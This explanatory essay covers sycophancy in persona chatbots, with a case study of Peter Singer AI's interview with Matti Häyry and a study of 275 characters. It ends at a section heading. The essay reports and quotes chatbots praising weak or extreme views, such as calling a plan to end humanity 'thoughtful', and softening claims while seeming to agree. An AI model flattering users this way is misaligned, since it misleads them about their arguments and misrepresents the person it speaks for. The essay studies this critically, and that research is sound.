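# Chatbots that speak as philosophers, the dead and the user's future self: flattery and fidelity

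## How does a language model speak as someone else, and what counts as flattery?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its training text includes letters, novels, interviews and transcripts, so it can continue a conversation in many voices. Students question chatbots that speak as Socrates. Bereaved people write to griefbots, which are chatbots that simulate a dead person for those who knew them. Other users consult a version of themselves at sixty, and Peter Singer AI answers in the manner of a living philosopher. The character a model speaks as, real or invented, is its *persona*. A persona that stands for a particular real person is a *simulated figure*.

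A simulated figure may state views that the real person never held. This is a failure of *fidelity*, which is how closely the figure's answers match what the person said or would have said. The figure may also flatter the user, giving praise and agreement where the real person would have objected. Flattery of this kind is usually a failure of fidelity too, because few people approve of everything they hear.

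### From predicted words to a character

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to reduce its prediction errors. Developers call the result a base model.

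*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two simple steps that get a base model to hold a conversation. A program alternates the model's text with the user's, and a hidden passage at the top gives a short description of one speaker and some sample lines. The model then continues the dialogue. If the passage describes a helpful assistant, the most likely next line is one that a helpful assistant would say.

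Developers of commercial systems use *post-training* to turn the text predictor into a dependable assistant. They first train the model on sample requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then train it on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers (preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The resulting model has a default character that is polite and eager to help. Its behavior in that character, with no persona assigned, is the *baseline* for judging any simulated figure.

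The simplest way to make a language model speak as someone else is a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. An instruction to answer as Immanuel Kant makes the model draw on what it learned from pre-training text by and about Kant, but adds no knowledge of him. For a private person, such as someone's grandmother, the model has almost nothing to draw on beyond what the prompt supplies.

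In *retrieval*, software searches the figure's *corpus* (the writings or records the figure is based on) before each answer and adds passages related to the user's message to the model's input. The model can then work from the person's own words, but only on subjects the person wrote about. Even then, a passage on duty gives little idea of how bluntly its author would have answered a first-year student.

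*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on chosen texts, such as the figure's books, which changes the model itself. It captures style and habits of argument, but it keeps no record of which page supports which claim, and it can also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention a case in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. They attribute this to the old names being evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century.

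The most laborious method is to train a model from scratch on texts from one period. Those texts contain nothing about later events, so the model cannot reveal knowledge of them. But it learns from far less text, and only from the sort of people whose words survive in print. It also needs further training to hold a conversation, and using modern examples for this can reintroduce modern manners.

### Do the assistant's manners survive the costume?

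Builders who use prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning mostly start from a model that is already an assistant. Whether the model keeps the assistant's politeness when it plays Kant depends on what happens inside it during role-play, and there are two well-known accounts of this.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model never settles on one character. It keeps a distribution over all the characters who could have produced the conversation so far, and each new line narrows or shifts that distribution. They compare this to twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, so it cannot have chosen one at the start. They say roles work the same way and that it is "role-play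 all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the roles.

If that is right, the assistant's manners are part of its role, and a good enough description of Kant should replace them. But descriptions are short, and the conversation extends and overwrites them as it goes on. The user writes half of that conversation, and a user who is warm, confident and plainly expecting agreement makes the model more likely to continue as a warm and agreeable partner. On this account, there should be little flattery at first and more later, depending on the user's tone. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, however, which have had no post-training.

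Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for the AI company Anthropic, propose a "persona selection model", in which pre-training gives a language model a large repertoire of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". They draw partly on studies of models' internal activity. Lu and colleagues found a direction in this activity that tracks how assistant-like a model's current character is. The direction exists before post-training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional human types. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end makes a model seem to forget that it is an assistant.

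The implications for a simulated Kant are not entirely clear. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own aims aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, who let those aims change how they play the part. They are describing a hidden character who plays the Assistant, but the distinction also applies to an Assistant who plays Kant. A faithful Assistant would set aside its usual manners when speaking as Kant. Their account also allows for "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more probable in everything the model writes, including the words of other characters.

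Marks and colleagues' evidence for leakage comes from a coin-flip test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user promises it a pleasant probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The passage stopped just before the result, so the model was completing the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, the post-trained model gave higher odds to the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the base model typically gave the two sides about even odds. This is good evidence that the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes for other people. But the test concerned preferences between tasks, so extending the result to compliments is an analogy. Marks and colleagues also offer rival explanations of the result and say they are unsure how complete their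 account is.

Still, the two accounts suggest different patterns of flattery. If leakage is the cause, every figure should be too warm from the first reply and by a similar amount, so Nietzsche and the grandmother should praise the same bad argument about as much as the plain assistant does. On the view of Shanahan and colleagues, the excess warmth should vary with the user's tone and build up over the conversation. Both accounts could be true, and the traits written into a character may also make it more or less ready to agree.

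### What sycophancy covers

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or arguments warrant. Researchers use the word inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found it applied to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding corrective feedback. For simulated figures, it helps to distinguish four kinds of behaviour.

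A model may give in to a user on questions of fact. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants factual questions, then told them the answer seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are long obsolete, but the test has become standard.

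A model may agree with opinions that no fact can settle. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who fails one exam and concludes that their future is ruined, and a chatbot that replies that they are probably right. They treat echoing a user's emotion as another type of flattery, such as telling a user who is furious at a colleague that anyone would be just as angry.

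A model may praise the same piece of work more warmly when the user says they wrote it or like it. Sharma and colleagues found this when they asked models for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions.

A model may also flatter users by telling them that they behaved well in a quarrel when they did not. Cheng (2025) points out that people often bring such quarrels to a chatbot because they want an outside view, and that unearned approval can strengthen harmful beliefs and behaviour.

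Praise needs particular care, because it can occur without agreement. A figure can call an objection profound and then reject it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tried to measure when praise is too much. They score the praise in a reply, $P$, and estimate the praise that the situation warrants, $W$. The estimate rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that user. The excess is

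$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

so a five-year-old who gets a sum right can earn a cheer that would be absurd for an engineer. By this measure 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. The averages hide a large difference between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. Shown the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which means nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found in it a poetic and contemplative quality. Anyone planning to discuss ethics with a simulated philosopher should find this discouraging.

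The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because what counts as "excessive" is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers, working without the researchers' guidelines, agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the gap between chemistry and morals is much too wide for differences in taste to explain.

Vennemeyer and colleagues compare praise with the user and the work. With a simulated figure, it also matters who is supposed to be speaking. *Unprompted flattery* is praise or agreement that the user did not ask for and that the figure's record gives no reason to expect. In an invented example, a student tells a simulated Kant that it must be right to lie to a friend about a bad haircut, because everyone ends up happier. The figure replies: "A most penetrating observation! You have grasped that the moral law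 must bend to human feeling." The student did not ask for a compliment, and the argument is weak. The historical Kant also argued, in a 1797 essay, that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding.

A chatbot playing Kant could also reject the student's argument, as Kant would have, and still flatter the student by calling it penetrating. Not all praise from the chatbot is flattery, though, because Kant himself could be generous. In 1789 he wrote to his former student Marcus Herz that none of his critics had understood him as well as Salomon Maimon. But Maimon had written a book-length study of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so the letter doesn't suggest that Kant would have given similar praise to the student's one sentence about a haircut.

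Flattery is "unprompted" if nobody requested it, even when it responds to something the user said. Du and colleagues observe that human flatterers steer a conversation towards openings for praise, whereas chatbots mostly flatter once the user has offered something to approve of. The simulated Kant, for example, flatters in response to an argument, without being asked to.

### Where the agreement comes from

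The usual explanation for flattery is preference training. If the people who compare answers tend to pick the one that agrees with the user, a model trained on their choices learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues tested whether people do tend to pick such answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. They described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped an answer get chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

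They also examined Claude 2's preference model, a program whose scores stand in for human judgment during training. It scored a persuasive defence of a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45% of the time.

A biased score does not by itself show that training makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. In an idealised version of preference training, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

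$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and let $p$ be the share of answers that agreed with the user beforehand. Training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

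Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. With made-up values of $p = 0.2$, $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_0 = 1$, agreement rises from 20% to about 27%. If $m_0$ is larger than $m_1$, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. If the model almost never agreed before training, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training adds very little agreement.

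To measure how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions with a false belief planted in them, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those questions and fell on the rest, as the formula predicts.

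The newest study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), tested whether most sycophancy comes from preference training. It ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models at successive stages of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results are more consistent with the formula than the paper's title suggests. If the scores favour correction on most questions, preference training should have mixed effects, and Sharma and colleagues had themselves suspected that the earlier stages contributed.

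In the stage-by-stage results, base models already gave up a correct answer under pressure in 59–78% of cases on one benchmark, and supervised fine-tuning lowered that figure. Base models scored 41–53% on the benchmark for protecting the user's self-image, which covers emotional validation and the avoidance of plain advice, and fine-tuning raised their scores to about 75–84%. Almost any character a model can play therefore seems capable of caving in. The soothing manner looks much more like something the Assistant acquires, so it could carry over when the Assistant plays someone else.

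Models that had already undergone preference training wrote a good part of the fine-tuning data, so the data may indirectly reflect human preferences. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning datasets related to personas tended to score high on an internal marker of sycophancy. This correlation doesn't show that playing a character causes flattery, and the high-scoring texts were also full of words like "glad" and "fun".

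Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 lineages of open models in 10 families. A lineage is the training path that leads to one released model. They showed each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user push back. In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training, which modestly raised or lowered how much they yielded. Post-training had a far larger effect on *which* stories a model yielded on. For one released model, Tülu-3 8B, the answers it gave without pressure explained part of this pattern, and its own preference-training stage accounted for 85% of the rest. A sibling trained differently from the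 same base model accounted for 19%. Two companies could therefore post-train the same base model differently, give it the same instructions to be Kant, and end up with figures that yield to quite different bad arguments.

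## Does a philosopher's chatbot argue back as the philosopher would?

Only a living philosopher can say whether a chatbot has answered as they would have. Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian who wrote *Animal Liberation*, has read an interview with Peter Singer AI, the chatbot that speaks for him, and has described where he would have objected. Other living philosophers have chatbots too. *Say Hello to this Philosopher's ExTRA* (2024), for example, introduced one trained on the works of Luciano Floridi, who writes about information and technology. Peter Singer AI is the best documented, because the interviewer, the builder and Singer have all published their views of the same conversation.

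### How Ghose built Peter Singer AI

Sankalpa Ghose, of the company Alethic Research, showed Singer a first version on a phone at a Princeton conference in October 2023. The public version followed in autumn 2024. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025), the article that contains the interview, describes a retrieval-based system. Singer supplied his writings, and colleagues added media information and interview transcripts. Ghose then wrote detailed instructions about the character, its preferred topics and its safety limits. Singer commented on trial conversations, explaining where he would have put something differently.

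Ghose mentions no fine-tuning, so the underlying model was probably still an ordinary assistant. It could draw on interview transcripts in which Singer answered people aloud, but a question about worms would usually retrieve what he has said about simple animals, not the times he contradicted an interviewer.

Singer noticed early on that the chatbot's tone was off. In *Is that what I think like?*, a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, Ghose quotes him as saying that the answers were accurate but that his own writing was "more direct and straightforward". Singer also disliked the word "delves". Ghose replied that he would add Singer's description of his writing to the chatbot's instructions and ban the words Singer avoided.

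### The roundworm

Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland who has known Singer since at least 1992, questioned the chatbot on its website on 1 December 2024. His first question was about *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm used in basic research. He said recent studies show that the worm meets many criteria for sentience, and asked whether scientists should, "in the name of precaution", stop experimenting on it or at least work under strict ethical scrutiny.

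The chatbot replied that it was still debated whether the worm could feel anything. It recommended scrutiny without a complete halt and said that this fitted the precautionary principle. Häyry objected that the principle is stricter and requires those who want to continue to prove first that their work is safe. He asked whether the chatbot had a different notion of precaution or he was mistaken. "Your understanding of the precautionary principle is correct," it answered, and it agreed that researchers should show that their work "does not cause unnecessary harm".

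The chatbot told Häyry that he was right, but the word "unnecessary" made its restatement of his principle much weaker. Häyry wanted proof of safety, whereas a utilitarian who thinks an experiment is worth the harm can call that harm necessary and carry on. In its next reply, the chatbot gave an openly utilitarian answer, in which the case for research depends on weighing benefits against harms.

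Singer was puzzled that the chatbot had brought up the precautionary principle. He thinks utilitarians should treat it as an application of their theory rather than as an independent principle. He sees it as a reminder not to neglect low probabilities when a choice offers a probable moderate gain and a slight risk of disaster. He was satisfied that the chatbot eventually "did revert to a utilitarian answer". He would also have said more clearly that an animal with only a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain, while admitting that nobody can be certain.

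The most likely reason the chatbot brought up precaution is that Häyry's first question did. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry writes that the chatbot started with a utilitarian defence of the research and gradually came to favour precaution after he introduced it. But in the transcript, precaution appears from the start, and the chatbot makes its clearest concession in its second reply, just after Häyry's first objection. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) notes that ordinary models often defer when a user challenges them in a follow-up message. Häyry wonders whether the chatbot understood the direction of Singer's published work better than Singer does, but it may only have been following its questioner.

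### Bad smells and the end of humanity

Later in the interview, Häyry brought up experiments that expose roundworms to odours they turn away from. He said he isn't allowed to expose other people to disgusting odours, and asked why anyone may do it to worms. He ended by asking whether he was being "too black-and-white", which clearly invited disagreement.

The chatbot said that humans are clearly sentient and have strong moral and legal protections, while the worm's status is uncertain. It warned against applying the same reasoning to humans without strong justification. It also told Häyry, "Your reflection on this issue is valuable."

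Singer would have attacked the premise. He wrote that farting in public "may get you dirty looks, but it isn't a crime". A research ethics committee might reject an experiment that exposed people to bad smells without their consent, but it might be mistaken. Singer thinks the experiment should go ahead if the subjects could easily move away and the research had a reasonable prospect of producing significant knowledge at no further risk. The chatbot's answer instead suggests that he accepts the rule about humans and only needs to explain why worms are different.

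Häyry then described himself as, among other things, a negative utilitarian and an antinatalist. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness, and in the strict version only suffering counts. Antinatalists think people should not have children. Häyry said he would close humanity down as humanely as possible over the next hundred years or so, and guessed the chatbot would not like this plan.

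The chatbot replied, "Your perspective is certainly a thoughtful and radical one." It added that "a more traditional utilitarian perspective" would also consider positive experiences and the benefits of human existence. It also said that Häyry's views contributed to important discussions.

The chatbot stated a utilitarian alternative but gave Häyry no reason to prefer it. Singer gave a reason in two sentences, using a standard type of counterexample in moral philosophy. Suppose someone could greatly increase the happiness of billions of people, but only by causing one person a slight, momentary pain, such as the prick of a vaccination needle. A strict negative utilitarian must say that this would be wrong, "but surely it isn't wrong".

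The chatbot instead asked what practical steps people could take to follow Häyry's views. Häyry suggested going vegan and "refrain[ing] from having that planned child". The chatbot called these "thoughtful steps", but it reworded the second as "considering the implications of bringing new individuals into existence". As with "unnecessary harm", it had agreed with a milder claim than Häyry's, though anyone reading quickly would think it agreed with him.

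The chatbot's last compliments are the strangest. Häyry said that he and a former partner had first decided not to have children, and that he had developed a philosophy afterwards to justify the decision. The chatbot replied that his stance reflected "thoughtful consideration of the ethical implications", which is nearly the opposite of what he had just said. When he suggested that people live first and find the justification later, it called this "insightful". Singer does not comment on this exchange, but in *Introducing Peter Singer AI* he says he has tried to challenge readers to rethink their moral responsibilities. There would be little point in that if moral arguments only ever justified what people already do.

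### How much weight can one interview bear?

Singer's overall verdict was favourable. He found nothing that the chatbot got "really wrong", though he agreed with Häyry that it was "less ready to state a firm opinion than I am" and less likely to argue back. When Häyry asked whether it was a utilitarian, it said yes and named hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure and pain are what matter. But it made very little use of that view to argue against the person it was talking to. Ignorance of Singer's ethics therefore can't fully explain the missing objections.

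One interview shows that this can happen, even with a chatbot that its subject helped to build and has authorised, but not how often. By December 2024 users in 100 countries had sent the chatbot more than 70,000 messages, and the same questions asked again might have drawn firmer answers. Singer's testimony is also limited, because Häyry had already mentioned the chatbot's "evasiveness on difficult issues" when he asked for Singer's opinion. Singer was also judging at leisure, by email, what he would have said in a live conversation, where he might have let some things pass. Ghose and colleagues didn't put the questions to the same model without the Singer persona, so we can't tell from the transcript how much of the softness was already in the model.

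Singer had one other chance to compare himself with the chatbot, when the Inter-American Development Bank's education blog asked them both the same questions about AI in education. The interviewers found the answers "strikingly aligned", though Singer thought the chatbot might be "a bit more cautious" than he is. The questions were open, and the interviewers weren't defending a position that either could have attacked, so the interviews are some evidence that the chatbot can reproduce Singer's opinions but almost none about whether it argues for them.

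By contrast, the philosopher Nigel Warburton found the chatbot more hectoring than Singer, whom he has also talked with in person. In The New World's *Everyday Philosophy* column, he writes that when he asked about eating animals, it argued in the first person that the practice is ethically problematic, particularly when it involves factory farms. It then asked whether he had ever thought about changing his diet. The more he asked about animals, the more it steered him towards veganism.

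So the chatbot can take a firm position. Perhaps it did so with Warburton because Singer has written so much about meat that there was plenty of text to retrieve. Another possible explanation is that Warburton asked for Singer's views, while Häyry kept offering his own. A model may readily state a strong opinion but seldom contradict a user's. Having a user argue at length for factory farming would help to separate these explanations.

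### "Excellent, friendly and efficient"

In a note to the interview, Ghose writes that the lack of confrontation "is a choice" and a consequence of instructing the persona to "aim to provide excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times". He says he could make the persona more challenging, but he worries about users who try to manipulate it into controversial statements that, out of context, would misrepresent Singer.

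In his blog post, Ghose calls the chatbot "a portrait" and its friendliness an artistic choice. The portrait shows Singer from one angle, as a welcoming person anybody can talk to. The Singer Häyry knows may be more confrontational, but Ghose asks whether that private personality is the same as the public persona Singer uses to invite people to engage with his ideas.

*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes companies and researchers who use "digital twin" for chatbots presented as faithful copies of a person. "Portrait" is a more modest term, but the chatbot introduced itself to Warburton as "a digital reflection" of Singer's ideas, and someone who believes that will mistake its approval for Singer's.

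The appeal to a public persona is weaker. In his most famous public argument, Singer asks why almost everyone would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, yet so few give the same money to save a child far away. The argument is meant to make comfortable readers uneasy, and in this respect Singer is at least as confrontational in public as in private.

Ghose's worry about manipulation is reasonable, but it mostly supports caution about what the chatbot says unprompted. A hostile user could also quote its agreement, and could now report that Peter Singer AI finds a plan for human extinction "thoughtful".

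The instruction is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Ghose, who gave it, reports no comparison with the instruction removed. And friendliness doesn't require agreement. In a very friendly email to Häyry, Singer himself recalls their dinner in Helsinki, jokes about gloomy Finns and is pleased that the dinner changed what Häyry eats, but he also rejects Häyry's negative utilitarianism and his claim about odours. A model told to be friendly could have done the same. This one appears to have responded to the instruction by not objecting, probably in part because of its training as an assistant.

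An example in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) also suggests that the underlying model contributes to the problem. A user posing as John Locke, the seventeenth-century empiricist, asked Google's Gemma model to evaluate his position. Gemma, with no persona assigned, replied, "Mr. Locke, it's an honor to converse with such an influential mind," and said that its own understanding of knowledge aligned with his. This is only one example, and the user, not the chatbot, was playing the philosopher. Still, Ghose's instruction may have strengthened a habit that the model already had, in which case rewriting the instruction would remove only part of the problem.

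### When does tact drop a view?

In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer thinks Ghose made the right initial choice. Singer expresses himself more strongly to a colleague than to a high school student, but a chatbot often can't tell how experienced its user is, so he considers a less confrontational approach "an appropriate default". He suggests that the chatbot could ask users about their background and adjust its answers.

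This is hard to fault as a rule about how strongly to word a reply, but the chatbot also left things out. Imagine a sixteen-year-old telling Singer that only suffering matters. Singer might answer, "I can see why suffering seems so urgent. But would it be wrong to prick one person's arm if that made billions of people much happier?" That reply is gentle but still contains the objection. If he called the idea thoughtful and moved on, the student couldn't know that he thought it mistaken. The student also needs the objection more than Häyry does, because Häyry, as a professional philosopher, can think of it unaided.

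One test of whether a chatbot has changed only the philosopher's manner is whether the user could afterwards report what the philosopher thinks of their claim, and roughly why. The chatbot passes this test on utilitarianism in general, because it told Häyry plainly where it stood. Häyry could have reported only that roundworm sentience is an open question, whereas Singer thinks it is unlikely. He would have reported the wrong view on odours. He could have guessed that Singer disagreed on negative utilitarianism, but he could not have said why.

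Häyry is also a poor example of a stranger who needs gentle handling. During the conversation he quoted the scientific literature on sentience and called himself a "qualifiedly sentiocentric negative utilitarian", which few high school students would do. His background was clear without the chatbot having to ask, but its manner stayed much the same to the end.

Making a chatbot sound tougher may not change what it concludes. In the Locke example, the researchers adjusted Gemma's internal activity to make it behave more like a sceptic. It then told "Locke" that it "must respectfully disagree" with his complete dismissal of innate knowledge. But when made to choose between two set answers, it chose the same one as before. Builders who want a figure to hold a view, not just sound as if it does, should probably check both what it says in conversation and which answer it chooses.

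### What other philosophers have found

Häyry's complaint was already common among philosophers who used ordinary assistants. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some saw limited uses, such as getting acquainted with a topic, but none thought that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. Interviewees called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly". The models laid out every side of a question without judging between them, and several interviewees found it easy to make a model contradict itself. Nobody had instructed these models to be friendly on Singer's behalf, which is another reason to doubt that Ghose's wording explains everything.

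The same researchers describe a better partner, called the Interlocutor. It takes positions, challenges the user, changes its mind when given a good reason and pursues questions of its own, and it can do all this politely. Giving a model a real philosopher's views looks like an easy way to create such a partner, and Peter Singer AI partly succeeded. One of the 21 had complained that models never ask "what do you think?", and the Singer chatbot ended each of its first ten replies to Häyry with roughly that kind of question. But the questions mostly invited him to say more about his own views. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) found something similar in case studies of chatbot conversations. Improvising actors accept what a partner offers and also build on resistance and tension, but the chatbots' characters concentrated on affirming the user.

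Newer models are much better at writing philosophy. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) had philosophy students and scholars grade answers without knowing who or what wrote them. In 2023, 16 graders gave GPT-3.5 an average of 2.85 out of 5 and philosophy professors 3.45. In 2025, 12 graders gave GPT-4.5 an average of 4.35 and the professors 3.91, and they rated GPT-4.5 higher even on originality.

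These scores are for single answers, each from a fresh session in which nobody argued back. In interviews, the same graders were much less impressed. One had challenged a model's argument for free will with a reductio ad absurdum, an attempt to show that the argument leads to an absurd conclusion. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The grader said that it doesn't feel the "pressure" of an argument. The model had kept its position, which the models in the 2024 interviews often failed to do, but it hadn't dealt with the objection.

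Some philosophers have had better results. *When the Parrot Talks Back, Part One* (Brewer and Boyles, 2025) presents a dialogue with ChatGPT, which had given Talbot Brewer the most extensive feedback he had ever received on a published essay. The essay was about the threat that AI text generators may pose to language and to humanity, a subject that gave ChatGPT something to dispute.

The evidence for dead philosophers is thinner. Humanitext's *BAR AI Socrate Event Report Released* (2025) describes a summer exhibition where visitors took their worries to an AI Socrates. Of the 314 who answered a survey, about 96% were satisfied or very satisfied, and many said it was easier to talk to than a person. In Plato's *Meno*, by contrast, a man whose definitions of virtue have failed under questioning compares Socrates to a fish that numbs anyone who touches it. The satisfaction scores don't show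 whether the exhibition's visitors enjoyed having their assumptions questioned or enjoyed being reassured.

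## Does playing a character make a model more agreeable, or less?

Häyry's interview with Peter Singer AI included no comparison with the plain assistant. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) made that comparison with 13 models and 275 invented characters. In most models, agreeable characters agreed with users more than disagreeable ones did. But in most models the characters also agreed less, on average, than the plain assistant did.

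### An experiment with 275 characters

Each character is a short description of someone's work, temperament and way of speaking. One is a private equity partner who buys struggling factories and strips their assets. Another is a monk who has taken a vow of poverty and prays all day for an end to the world's suffering. The models are small, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone can download them.

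The researchers scored each character's agreeableness by having each model complete a personality questionnaire about the character. The model rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described the character. The researchers then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score therefore reflects the model's own interpretation of the character's description.

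Each character then responded to 4,950 opinions, 150 on each of 33 subjects, each with a request for agreement. For example, one user thinks schools should abolish grades, and another has heard that people who talk about their mental health at work only want attention. The model had to begin its answer with "agree" (scored 1), "partially agree" or "partially disagree" (both 0.5), or "disagree" (0). The same models also answered as a generic assistant to provide a baseline.

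The table gives Shah and colleagues' average agreement scores. The last column gives the correlation $r$, which can range from −1 to 1, between a character's agreeableness and its agreement with users.

| Model | Assistant | All characters | More agreeable half | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
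| LFM2 2.6B | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

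In nine models, the more agreeable characters tended to agree more, and the correlation is statistically significant. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it was playing. In the other three models, the more agreeable characters tended to agree slightly less.

The researchers also compared the more and less agreeable halves of the cast using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. It ranges from 0.46 to 1.28 across the nine models. The abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, for SmolLM3 3B, but the tables list 0.46 for that model. Calculating $d$ from the model's averages and spread also gives about 0.46, so the abstract is probably wrong.

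A high correlation doesn't mean that the characters agreed a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, the less agreeable half of the characters scored 0.01 and the more agreeable half 0.09, while the assistant scored 0.36. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half agreed less than the assistant, though the gap was smaller in the others.

### Calculating the gap

Shah and colleagues combine the change from the baseline with the character's personality in a figure they call the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

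$$\text{TTG} = (S_{\text{persona}} - S_{\text{base}}) \times (1 + A)$$

Here $S_{\text{persona}}$ is the character's agreement score, $S_{\text{base}}$ is the assistant's and $A$ is the character's agreeableness. A positive result means that the character agrees more than the assistant. With the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, where $A$ is 0.46, the formula gives

$$(0.05 - 0.36) \times (1 + 0.46) = -0.31 \times 1.46 \approx -0.45$$

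Gemma 3 1B, the one model whose characters agreed much more than its assistant, has an average $A$ of 0.54:

$$(0.59 - 0.37) \times (1 + 0.54) = 0.22 \times 1.54 \approx 0.34$$

The paper reports −0.43 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma. The Llama figures differ because the researchers calculated the gap for each character and then averaged the gaps, whereas the calculations above multiply averages. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. For Llama, the covariance is the correlation times the two spreads, about $0.87 \times 0.08 \times 0.20 \approx 0.014$. Adding it changes the result from −0.453 to −0.439, and rounding in the published averages can explain the remaining difference. For Gemma, the covariance is only about −0.002, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

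Multiplying by $1 + A$ can make one character look more truthful than another even when both agree with users equally often. If two characters both score 0.10 below the assistant, and their agreeableness is 0.2 and 0.8, their gaps are −0.12 and −0.18, so the more agreeable one looks more truthful. "Truthfulness" is also a strange name for this measure, because the researchers chose opinions that no fact can settle. The plain difference in agreement is easier to interpret.

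### Why did the characters disagree so much?

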